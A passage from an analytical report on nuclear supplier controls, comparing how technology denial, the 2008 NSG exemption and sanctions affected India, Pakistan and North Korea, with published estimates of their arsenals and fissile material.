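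The choice of end point matters as much. ISRO's engine was almost four years later if the end point is a successful flight instead of a first attempt. For computers, even the speed is uncertain. C-DAC rated the PARAM 10000 at 100,000 million operations a second, according to Down To Earth's *Giga-hit or mega-flop?*. The same year, GAO gave the PARAM series about 2,000 million theoretical operations a second (MTOPS). GAO's figure may describe an older model, and India had not let American officials test the machines. Converting a speed gap into years also requires an assumption about how fast computers improve. A machine ten times slower than the best is about three years behind if speeds double every year, and five years behind if they double every eighteen months.

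A refusal can also change how hard the buyer works to build its own version. ISRO neglected its own cryogenic work while it hoped to import, and might have had an Indian engine sooner if every supplier had refused it in the 1970s. C-DAC might never have existed if Washington had sold India the larger Cray. In both cases, denial delayed India's use of the best foreign product but may have led it to make its own sooner.

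Better evidence could narrow these uncertainties. ISRO's internal schedules would show which problems delayed the engine and for how long, and whether its engineers were waiting for answers that the Russians had refused to give. India received the technology for another engine, the French Viking, in the 1970s, and the time ISRO took to build and fly its version would test whether six years was ever realistic. So would the development times of countries that made cryogenic engines without being refused help, counted from the start of serious work.

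The best test for computers would be to run the same weapons calculations on a Cray and a PARAM, including the time needed to rewrite the programs. The nuclear laboratory's records could then show whether the lack of a faster computer had delayed any weapon design. India has published nothing of the kind, and any records that exist are probably secret.

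## Does acceptance restrain a capable state? India and Pakistan

By the late 1980s India and Pakistan could both make bombs without any supplier's consent. Other governments could still try to influence whether they tested, how many weapons they built and what they sold abroad. Neither country had joined the NPT, and both came under the same American sanctions after testing in May 1998. In 2008 the NSG reopened nuclear trade to India but not to Pakistan. If trade and recognition restrain a nuclear-armed state, India should have shown more restraint since then than Pakistan has. This is the closest comparison available, but it is rough because the two countries also differ in size, wealth and enemies.

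### India after the cut-off

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the 1974 test. Canada left behind one working power reactor in Rajasthan and a half-built one beside it, which Indian engineers finished in 1981. India then built more reactors of the same type at Kalpakkam and elsewhere. These reactors use heavy water and natural uranium, so a country cut off from foreign suppliers can fuel them without an enrichment plant. But two American-built reactors at Tarapur needed enriched fuel, which France and later China and Russia supplied after American shipments ended.

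India's nuclear power programme fell far behind its plans. The India Forum (2019) quotes Prime Minister Manmohan Singh telling parliament in August 2005 that planners in the 1970s had set a target of 10,000 megawatts. In 2005 India had less than 3,000.

The cut-off harmed the weapons programme much less. According to *Countries*, a profile by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), India made its weapons plutonium in two reactors near Mumbai. CIRUS, the Canadian one, produced 40 megawatts of heat. Dhruva, which India built itself and started in 1985, produces 100. India also opened a pilot enrichment plant in 1985 and a larger one in about 1990, mainly to fuel submarines. The cut-off deprived India of a good deal of electricity, but India still more than doubled its capacity to make plutonium for bombs.

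### Pakistan and the American laws

Pakistan lost its supplier too. In 1976, Canada stopped sending fuel for the reactor it had built in Karachi, and Pakistan learned to make the fuel itself. But the main pressure on Pakistan came from American aid laws, which Congress tightened three times.

The Symington amendment of 1976 barred aid to countries that imported enrichment equipment without putting all their nuclear plants under inspection. The Glenn amendment of 1977 did the same for reprocessing and also punished nuclear explosions. President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan under the Symington amendment in April 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the policy changed, and in 1981 Congress waived the law so that President Reagan could offer Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years. The Pressler amendment of 1985 allowed the aid to continue only if the president certified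 each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.

Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, signed the certificate every year through 1989, while evidence of a Pakistani bomb accumulated. In October 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan, Bush declined to sign. The United States stopped aid and withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already begun paying for.

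The timing made the penalty much less useful. Washington paid Pakistan while the programme was still incomplete, and imposed the full penalty only when there was little left to prevent. As its one concession, Pakistan reportedly stopped producing weapons-grade uranium from about 1991 until 1998, though it kept its centrifuges and the material it had. Sanctions on a capable state may thus have slowed the growth of its arsenal for several years, but they did not lead it to give the arsenal up.

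### May 1998

India exploded three nuclear devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee's government then announced a voluntary moratorium on testing. President Clinton urged Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, not to test in response, and offered aid and the withheld aircraft. Sharif faced loud demands at home to respond. Pakistan announced five explosions on 28 May and one more on 30 May, and declared its own moratorium in June.

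The Glenn amendment required Clinton to punish both countries. The United States ended most aid, arms sales and government credit, and the leading industrial countries held up World Bank loans. India coped easily. In August 1998 its largest state bank raised $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. Pakistan, already short of foreign currency, froze the dollar accounts in its banks and came close to default.

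American wheat growers did not want to lose Pakistan as a customer, so Congress exempted farm credits from the penalties within two months. That autumn it let the president waive many of the others. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining penalties on both countries on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The penalties for testing had lasted forty months and ended for reasons that had little to do with what either country had done about its weapons. This counts against Miller's argument that credible penalties deter, at least where Washington expects to need the offender's help.

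### A shortage of uranium

The one thing India still needed from suppliers was uranium. According to Business Standard, its reactors had run at over 80 percent of capacity in 2000–01 but at only 40 to 50 percent in 2006–07, because domestic supply was too small. In May 2008 Shreyans Kumar Jain, head of the state company that runs the reactors, put the figure at 48 percent and urged the government to conclude its nuclear agreement with the United States quickly, according to Asian Age's *SOS on uranium fuel supply* (2008). A fall from 80 to 48 percent means the same reactors produce 40 percent less electricity. An unnamed official had earlier told the BBC, "The truth is we were desperate," according to Foreign Policy In Focus.

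India had plenty of uranium in the ground. Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment, who had advised the American negotiators, blamed the shortage on too little mining and milling. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (2008) found poor planning. The reactor company had requested the fuel it expected to get instead of the fuel it needed, which hid the shortage and made the company's performance look better than it was. Curtis (2007) wrote in *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage*, a paper from an American government laboratory, that the weapons programme made the shortage worse.

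*A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) cites India as a country that can turn denial into a long-term advantage by developing its own technology. This view fits India's reactors, which denial had stopped constraining by the mid-1980s, but not its fuel shortage. Denial still limited India's uranium supply in 2008, because the country had built reactors faster than it had opened mines and could not make up the shortfall with imports.

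The uranium shortage gave suppliers leverage over India's electricity but very little over its nuclear weapons. A reactor making weapons plutonium needs fresh fuel often, because plutonium left in too long becomes less suitable for weapons. Even so, the Dhruva reactor would use only about 24 tonnes of uranium a year if it ran two-thirds of the time, while India's power reactors needed several hundred. India could always have fuelled Dhruva first. Suppliers could therefore ask for inspections and promises in return for fuel, but they could not expect India to give up its arsenal.

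### What India promised and what it kept

Singh and Bush announced the outline of an agreement on 18 July 2005. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection. In return, the United States would change its own law and ask other suppliers to change theirs. Bush also wanted India as a partner against a rising China, which helps explain why Washington asked for less than many nonproliferation specialists wanted.

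According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), the members adopted the exemption by consensus after a three-day meeting in Vienna that ended on 6 September 2008. Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, had helped to win over doubtful governments with a statement repeating India's commitments, which the *Indian Journal of International Law* later printed as Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists the main ones:

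- to separate civilian from military plants in stages and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards;
- to sign an Additional Protocol covering the civilian plants;
- to refrain from selling enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that do not have it;
- to run an effective system of export controls and follow the NSG's lists and guidelines;
- to continue its moratorium on testing and work towards a treaty ending the production of material for weapons.

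In return, members may sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for civilian plants under inspection. The stricter rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology still apply.

India kept much of its nuclear program closed to inspection. Its separation plan of 2006 opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection but left out the other eight, the Dhruva reactor and the enrichment plants. India also decided not to open any of its reprocessing plants (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI). India's Additional Protocol, in force since 2014, is much narrower than the model protocol and mostly concerns reports on exports. The exemption did not limit India's warheads or its production of material for them.

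The exemption addresses even India's promise not to test only indirectly. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out that it does not specify what would happen after a test. Any member can call for consultations under paragraph 16 of the NSG's guidelines, which lists a nuclear explosion as a reason to consult and an end to supplies as one possible response. Members would have to agree on a joint response, but any of them could stop its own sales. American law is stricter, because the Hyde Act of 2006, which allowed the agreement, withdraws that permission if India tests.

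### Could imported uranium free Indian uranium for bombs?

Critics feared that the agreement would help India make more weapons, even if inspectors tracked all the imported fuel. If foreign uranium ran the inspected reactors, India could use more of its own uranium in the uninspected ones. Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) warned in *Fissile Materials in South Asia* that the separation plan might let India rapidly expand its capacity to make weapons material.

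A rough calculation shows how uranium imports could help India make more plutonium for weapons. A typical Indian power reactor of the time produced 220 megawatts of electricity, or about 750 megawatts of heat. By changing its fuel early, India could use one to make nearly 200 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in a good year, enough for almost fifty bombs at four kilograms each. But this would take about 220 tonnes of uranium, seven times the reactor's normal consumption. While India was short of uranium, it would have had to shut down other reactors to do this. With imports, it could keep them running.

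Tellis answered the critics in *Atoms for War?* (2006). He calculated that if the eight uninspected reactors used a quarter of their cores to make weapons-grade material for the rest of their lives, they and the other plants involved would need 26,000 to 36,000 tonnes of uranium, well within India's known reserves. India could therefore build as large an arsenal as it wanted without imports. This argument is convincing over decades but less so for the years around 2008, because Tellis agreed that India could not then mine and mill uranium quickly enough to supply its reactors.

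The record since then supports Tellis on the size of the effect. Critics he quotes predicted that India's capacity would rise from between six and ten bombs a year to several dozen. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, estimated that India had 80 to 100 warheads. Kristensen and Korda put the total at about 190 in January 2026, so India has added seven or eight a year. There is no sign that India has used its power reactors to make plutonium for weapons on a large scale.

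That may change. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports an estimate that India has made enough military plutonium for 140 to 225 warheads, so it may have little left over. But India has also set aside about ten tonnes of plutonium from uninspected power reactors to fuel breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, so ten tonnes would be enough for more than a thousand, although weapon designers prefer purer plutonium.

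India's first large breeder reactor, at Kalpakkam, is also closed to inspectors. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told the UN General Assembly that the reactor had reached criticality, meaning it could sustain a chain reaction, according to the Free Press Journal's *India Deepens Nuclear Science Cooperation With Global South As 'Vishwa Bandhu'* (2026). The physicists Alexander Glaser and M. V. Ramana estimated in 2007 that it could produce about 140 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for 35 bombs. If India chooses this route, the critics' figure of several dozen bombs a year is now physically possible.

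### Pakistan gets reactors anyway

Pakistan asked for an agreement like India's. On a visit to Islamabad in March 2006, Bush said the two countries had different needs and histories. The obvious difference was Khan's network, exposed two years before. In 2015 American officials reportedly explored a deal in which Pakistan would limit its weapons in return for support at the NSG, but Pakistan rejected limits and no deal was reached.

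China sold Pakistan reactors without requiring any such limits. The first contract, for Chashma in Punjab, dates from 1991. China joined the NSG in 2004 and so accepted the rule against selling to countries that keep some plants closed to inspectors. It then argued that the rule did not apply to further reactors at Chashma because its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States objected but could not stop the sales. China has since added two much larger reactors at Karachi. All six Chinese reactors now produce electricity under IAEA safeguards.

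So Pakistan lost less by refusing than the rules suggest. It has only one supplier, and therefore less choice of technology and price, but it got the reactors without making India's promises. This weakens the exemption as an incentive, because Pakistan has little reason to limit its arsenal in exchange for access to a market when China will sell to it regardless.

### The two records compared

Kristensen and Norris estimated Pakistan's arsenal at 90 to 110 warheads in about 2011, slightly larger than India's, and expected it to grow to 150 to 200 within ten years. The table compares the two countries, using Kristensen and Korda's latest estimates for warheads and material.

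| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Announced nuclear tests since May 1998 | None | None |
| Warheads in about 2011–12 | 80–100 | 90–110 |
| Warheads in January 2026 | About 190 | About 170 |
| Plutonium for weapons | 0.73 tonnes, give or take 0.17 | 0.62 tonnes, give or take 0.21 |
| Highly enriched uranium | About 6 tonnes, for submarine fuel | About 5.5 tonnes, for weapons |
| Still producing material for weapons | Yes | Yes |
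| Warheads deployed | Possibly a few, on one submarine | None known |
| Power reactors under inspection | 14 of the 22 in the 2006 plan | All six |
| Known sales of enrichment technology | None | Khan's, exposed by 2004 |

Acceptance made no visible difference to arsenal size. India overtook Pakistan after the exemption, while Pakistan's total has stayed level for several years. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and Johns, 2023) estimated that Pakistan's total could reach 200 by 2025, but *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) still counted 170 and moved the date for 200 to the late 2020s. The level total need not mean restraint, since Pakistan has enough material for about 370 bombs, at 25 kilograms of uranium or four of plutonium each. That is more than twice the number it is thought to have assembled. All these warhead counts rest partly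 on guesses about how many each missile or aircraft would carry, so small differences between them mean little.

Kristensen and Korda think India may have begun to send a submarine on occasional patrols with nuclear warheads aboard. Pakistan keeps its warheads in central storage, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. India's planners increasingly focus on China, which had about 620 warheads in January 2026, and uranium from Canada or Kazakhstan does not change that threat. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) lists India, Pakistan and Israel as still making material for weapons, and says North Korea is able to make it. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have all stopped making it for weapons, though most stopped only once they had far more than India has now.

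India does look better on exports. But its record was already good before 2008, and Singh presented the exemption as recognition of that record in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008). The exemption rewarded restraint that already existed, though the prospect of a reward may have helped. India passed a stronger export-control law in 2005, while it was negotiating with Washington. Inspectors also gained permanent access to several power reactors that India had built itself and could have kept closed to them. India can no longer use those reactors to add to its weapons stock without breaking an agreement. That is a real limit, even though India kept enough other reactors closed to inspectors to build whatever weapons it wants.

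### Why India has not tested again

India announced its testing moratorium in May 1998, ten years before the exemption and seven years before anyone outside government knew such an agreement was possible. Pakistan has kept a moratorium just as long without an exemption. The exemption therefore cannot be the reason either country stopped testing, though it could be one reason India has not resumed.

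India explained its 1998 moratorium on testing by saying that five explosions had given its scientists the data they needed. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped to direct the tests, disagreed. He said that the hydrogen bomb among them had produced far less energy than officials announced, and argued that India needed to test again. The government and its nuclear scientists rejected the claim. If Santhanam is right, India has been giving up something of military value by not testing, and other pressures must be helping to keep the moratorium in place.

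One such pressure is the likely reaction to whichever country tests first. An Indian test would give Pakistan a reason to test, as it did in 1998, and might give China one too. China has conducted about 45 tests to India's six, but it could still learn from more with modern instruments. North Korea is the only country to have announced a nuclear test since May 1998, so India would also get most of the blame for ending a long pause. Pakistani officials say their country will not be the first to resume testing. This explanation has the advantage of fitting both India and Pakistan.

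The exemption gives India, but not Pakistan, more to lose from a nuclear test. Business Standard reports that capacity use in Indian reactors recovered to as much as 70 percent once India signed fuel contracts with firms in three countries. A test could put this fuel at risk. India foresaw this and negotiated for the right to stockpile fuel against an interruption. It could also hope that some suppliers would keep selling, as Russia did in 2001 when it sent fuel to Tarapur over American objections. The threat of a cutoff is real, but it may take effect slowly, and India would have time to bargain.

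It would be easier to tell these reasons apart if another country tested first. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing on an equal basis with other countries. If an American, Russian or Chinese explosion ended the pause, India would no longer face the consequences of going first, but it could still lose foreign fuel by testing. If India then continued its moratorium, that would be much better evidence of the exemption's effect than its restraint since 2008. For now, India's 1998 choice and the consequences of going first explain nearly everything that the exemption could.

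### Did the exemption damage the treaty?

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision to exempt India "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The NPT's non-nuclear members had given up the bomb partly in return for nuclear trade, and India now had both. Other countries could conclude that they too could have both if they held out long enough. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, also condemned American pressure on six governments that had openly opposed the exemption. Broinowski's *Undermining Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (2014) makes a similar complaint about Australia's and Japan's later nuclear dealings with India.

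WILPF's claim that the exemption violates the NPT is doubtful on the treaty's text, because the exemption keeps the safeguards that Article III requires on whatever a party supplies. It waived the NSG's stricter demand for inspection of all a buyer's nuclear plants. However, the NPT's members had endorsed that demand for new contracts when they extended the treaty in 1995, and most of them had no say in the exemption because they do not belong to the NSG.

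Defenders replied that India would never disarm in order to buy reactors. Thirty-four years of refusals by suppliers had not persuaded it to, so the practical choice was between inspecting some of its plants and inspecting hardly any. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, supported the agreement for this reason. Singh said it marked the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream".

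No state has left the NPT since India got its exemption in 2008, and none is known to have started a weapons programme because of it. The treaty's members agreed on a final document at their 2010 review conference. They failed to agree in 2015, 2022 and 2026, but *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) traces each deadlock to a single regional issue. The issue in 2026 was Iran, and in none of the three years was it India. The legislators in Tehran who want to leave the treaty cite bombing and sanctions as their reasons.

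"Disaster" was therefore too strong a word, but the exemption did do harm. It made it harder for Washington to object when China sold reactors to Pakistan on much weaker legal grounds. India had promised the NSG to work towards a treaty to stop producing material for nuclear weapons, but Pakistan has blocked talks on that treaty at the Conference on Disarmament since 2009. Pakistani diplomats cite the exemption as one reason, though Pakistan already worried about India's larger stocks and might have blocked the talks anyway.

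India waited 34 years for acceptance and lost electricity generation in the meantime. It succeeded because it had a good export record, a large market and a rivalry with China that Washington valued. Few governments looking to India's example while considering a bomb could count on all three. Pakistan and North Korea might have hoped to follow India, but neither has received the same treatment.

### Still outside the group

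The exemption let India buy but did not make it a member of the NSG. India applied to join in May 2016, and Pakistan did a week later. The members met in Seoul that June and agreed only to keep discussing how states outside the NPT might take part, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). The News' *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani account, names China, Switzerland and Austria among the governments that resisted. China has been the most persistent. It wants India to sign the NPT first, while the United States considers India fully qualified, according to ThePrint's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

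Neither India nor Pakistan had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group by December 2026. In May, Argentina's ambassador reviewed the group's work since 2022 for the NPT conference without mentioning either country's application (Tropepi, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*). India was still gathering support in June, when Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

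India has lost little by waiting. In July 2026 Australia agreed to sell it uranium, twelve years after the two countries signed a nuclear agreement (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). The next month India said it would open its nuclear industry to private and foreign investors (The Express Tribune, 2026, *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology*). CAPSS (2026), an Indian military think tank, lists legitimacy and access to advanced technology as the aims of the membership bid. Membership would not entitle India to enrichment or reprocessing technology, but it would give India a say in the rules and a veto over Pakistan's application.

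## What does leaving the treaty cost? North Korea

Suppliers eventually forgave India for building a bomb outside the NPT, but they have not forgiven North Korea, which joined the treaty, left it in 2003 and went on to build an arsenal. North Korea faced very little penalty when it left. The heavy penalties came years later, in response to its nuclear and missile tests, and Russia and China have since weakened them.

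### A reactor that needed no supplier

The Soviet Union gave North Korea a small research reactor in the 1960s. North Korean engineers built a larger one themselves at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and started it in 1986. They chose a British type from the 1950s whose design was public. It burns natural uranium and uses graphite to slow the neutrons, so North Korea needed neither an enrichment plant nor imported fuel. The reactor could generate 5 megawatts of electricity and make about six kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for at least one bomb. North Korea also built a reprocessing plant and began work on reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts.

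North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 because the Soviet Union made this a condition for selling it power reactors, which never arrived. The treaty gave it 18 months to accept inspections, but it took more than six years. When IAEA inspectors came in 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times and had probably hidden some of the plutonium. The IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

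In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors set aside the ones that would have shown how much plutonium it had already made. The Pentagon drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and persuaded Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, to accept a freeze on its nuclear program. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October, ending what the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* calls an 18-month crisis.

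### What the Agreed Framework delivered

North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it. In return, the United States promised two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for bombs, and fuel oil until the first was running. A consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would build the reactors. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the deal delayed both the dismantling and the inspection of the waste sites by at least five years. North Korea could therefore keep its plants, and keep what it knew about the missing plutonium secret, until it saw whether the reactors arrived.

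| Promise in 1994 | Position in autumn 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactor, reprocessing plant and two unfinished reactors | Frozen since 1994, with inspectors present |
| North Korea stores the 8,000 fuel rods and later sends them abroad | In sealed storage at Yongbyon |
| North Korea dismantles its plants and opens the waste sites | Not yet due |
| United States supplies 500,000 tonnes of oil a year | Supplied, sometimes late |
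| United States arranges two reactors by 2003 | Builders had only begun pouring concrete |
| Both sides ease trade barriers and open diplomatic offices | Some American sanctions eased, no offices open |

The freeze lasted eight years, and its largest effect was on the two unfinished reactors. Judging by their size, they could have made up to 300 kilograms of plutonium a year, but they decayed during the freeze and North Korea never completed them. SIPRI estimates North Korea's entire plutonium stock at about 40 kilograms, which the two reactors could have made in less than two months at that rate.

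North Korea and the United States both helped to delay the new reactors. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement*, which assessed the first six months, found that North Korea had kept its promise to freeze the programme. It also reported that talks broke down in April 1995 because North Korea went back on its agreement to let South Korea take part. The US Congress, meanwhile, was reluctant to pay for the oil. By January 2002 the reactors due in 2003 were not expected until "well beyond 2010", according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

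### Enrichment and the exit

The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. Khan's network nevertheless supplied North Korea with about two dozen centrifuges around the end of the 1990s. In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted officials in Pyongyang about enrichment. The Americans reported that the officials admitted to a programme, which North Korea later denied.

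The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments that November. In December North Korea broke the seals at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. It argued that one day's notice was enough because it had already served the rest of the required three months in 1993. The other parties have never formally decided whether the withdrawal was valid. The chairs of their meetings have kept North Korea's nameplate out of sight to avoid raising the question.

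The IAEA referred the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Council members expressed concern in April but did nothing, partly because China opposed any action. North Korea had lost the oil and would soon lose the reactors, but because of the dispute over enrichment, not as a penalty for leaving the treaty. Meanwhile, North Korea separated plutonium from the 8,000 stored rods, which held enough for about six bombs.

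A later deal with the United States and four neighbours stopped the reactor again in 2007. The deal broke down over how to check North Korea's declaration of its plutonium, and the inspectors left for the last time in April 2009. CISAC, Stanford University's security studies centre, records that North Korea restarted the frozen plutonium plants, then revealed an enrichment plant and an experimental light-water reactor.

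### Six tests and the sanctions that followed

North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. The explosive yield rose from less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT in the first test to more than 100,000 tonnes in the last. The Security Council responded to each test, and to some missile launches, with new sanctions.

| Trigger | Resolution | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
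| Test, October 2006 | 1718 | Bans on nuclear and missile goods, heavy weapons and luxury goods |
| Test, May 2009 | 1874 | Ban on all its arms exports; cargo inspections; a panel of experts to report violations |
| Test, February 2013 | 2094 | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
| Test, January 2016 | 2270 | Limits on coal and iron exports, with a large exemption; inspection of all cargo |
| Test, September 2016 | 2321 | Coal exports capped at 7.5 million tonnes or $400 million a year |
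| Long-range missiles, July 2017 | 2371 | Full ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports |
| Test, September 2017 | 2375 | Ban on textile exports; cap on refined oil imports |
| Long-range missile, November 2017 | 2397 | Refined oil capped at 500,000 barrels a year; ban on machinery imports; workers abroad to go home by the end of 2019 |

Until 2016 the sanctions mainly targeted weapons, the people who bought them and luxury goods. The council began to cut North Korea's ordinary trade only after the fourth test, thirteen years after the country left the treaty. These later measures reduced trade as intended, and South Korean estimates show exports falling from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $240 million in 2018. By then North Korea had tested a device powerful enough to be a hydrogen bomb, and missiles that could probably reach the American mainland.

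### Evasion and the end of the UN panel

North Korea evaded the oil cap by transferring fuel between tankers at sea, often with their tracking signals switched off. It shipped coal to Chinese waters in the same way and kept workers abroad after the deadline. The UN panel also investigated 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023 that brought in about $3 billion, mostly in cryptocurrency. That averages a little over $400 million a year, about as much as the 2016 cap had allowed the country to earn from coal. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from one exchange, Bybit, six times the value of all the country's recorded exports in 2018.

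China and Russia had voted for every resolution in the table, but in May 2022 they vetoed the next one. By then Russia was at war in Ukraine, and it soon began buying North Korean shells and missiles, which the sanctions forbid. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, while China abstained. The panel needed a new mandate every year, so it closed that April. The sanctions have no end date, so Russia could not cancel them with a veto.

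Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced a replacement for the old panel in October 2024, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It publishes reports on violations but has no UN mandate. The old panel included Chinese and Russian experts, which slowed its work but made its findings harder for their governments to dismiss. Most banks and trading companies still avoid North Korea, so *Nuclear Arsenal of North Korea*, an online reference page, slightly overstates the problem when it describes UN enforcement as having "effectively collapsed". But China and Russia, the neighbours best placed to enforce the sanctions, have little wish to. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy grew by 3.7 percent in 2024, its fastest rate in eight years.

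It is less clear whether Russia is also helping the nuclear programme. *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure* (Feng, 2026) reports that South Korean officials suspect Russia may be giving technical help with a nuclear-powered submarine.

### Making centrifuges at home

In November 2010 North Korea showed its enrichment plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. His hosts said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges, all made in North Korea. Hecker also records the chief engineer's claim that North Korea could make every component of the new reactor beside the plant.

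Kemp and Joshua Pollack, a Washington analyst, searched public sources in 2013 and found support for such claims (MIT News). Pollack told Connecticut Public (2013) that he knew of no North Korean attempt to buy one key input abroad since the late 1990s. Either North Korea was hiding its imports very well or it had learned to make the input. If it was making the parts, Pollack said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. experts*, "we can't catch them in the act". He concluded that export controls, sanctions and the seizure of shipments had probably reached their limit.

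Albright's institute disagreed and pointed to China's role in supplying the programme, according to DefenceTalk's *US think tank disputes North Korea nuclear progress report*. An earlier report by the institute, covered by 6abc, had found that North Korea often bought enrichment goods in China or shipped them through it. The institute saw no evidence that the Chinese government approved, but thought it was doing too little to stop the trade. On this view, controls could still work if China enforced them.

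Both sides may be right about different parts. Heinonen (2020), a former head of IAEA safeguards, cites purchases in about 2002 and 2003 that could have supplied 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges, and later ones that could have supplied several thousand more. But he found no evidence that North Korea had bought maraging steel, the very strong alloy used in the rotors of its Pakistani design. North Korea seems to have imported some materials in bulk and learned to make the most closely watched one itself. Recent estimates put the number of centrifuges well above 12,000, so it must have obtained more material since, but outsiders have not detected enough purchases to explain the increase. By about 2010, suppliers could no longer prevent North Korea from enriching uranium by refusing to sell to it, and controls have not kept the programme small since then.

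### Counting bombs from photographs

Plutonium production is easier to track than uranium enrichment because satellite images can show when a reactor is running. *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant*, published by the specialist website 38 North (2020), concluded that a suspected enrichment site near Pyongyang probably made something else. The IAEA now counts Kangson as an enrichment plant.

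*Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*, by the London verification organisation VERTIC, shows how uncertain estimates of North Korea's enriched uranium were. VERTIC had estimated that the country could have made between 280 kilograms and 2.1 tonnes of highly enriched uranium by the end of 2023, enough for 11 to 84 bombs at 25 kilograms each. In September 2024 and January 2025, state media published photographs of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, touring two centrifuge halls. Straight Arrow News' *Analysts uncovered North Korea's largest nuclear expansion yet* describes how analysts matched the photographs to satellite images, built 3D models of the halls and counted the light reflections on the rows of centrifuges. VERTIC then narrowed its estimate to between 1.8 and 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025.

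The best evidence about North Korea's uranium therefore comes from pictures its government chose to release. Specialists interpret them differently. VERTIC thinks the machines match those Hecker saw in 2010, while 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) identifies them as another type. In June 2026 Kim toured a new plant, which the IAEA places at Yongbyon. Van Diepen's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites one expert's count of about 4,600 centrifuges in 28 cascades (groups of linked machines). VERTIC also found 28 cascades but counted 9,184 centrifuges, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. The counts differ on the size of each cascade, with about 164 machines in the first and 328 in the second.

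VERTIC estimates that with the new plant North Korea could make about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for 15 bombs (International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026)). That is about twice as many bombs as India has been adding each year. Kim says capacity more than doubled in five years, and Davenport notes in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026) that Kim appears to have set a new target for the number of warheads. Builders put up the shell of another extension at Yongbyon between mid-September and late October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

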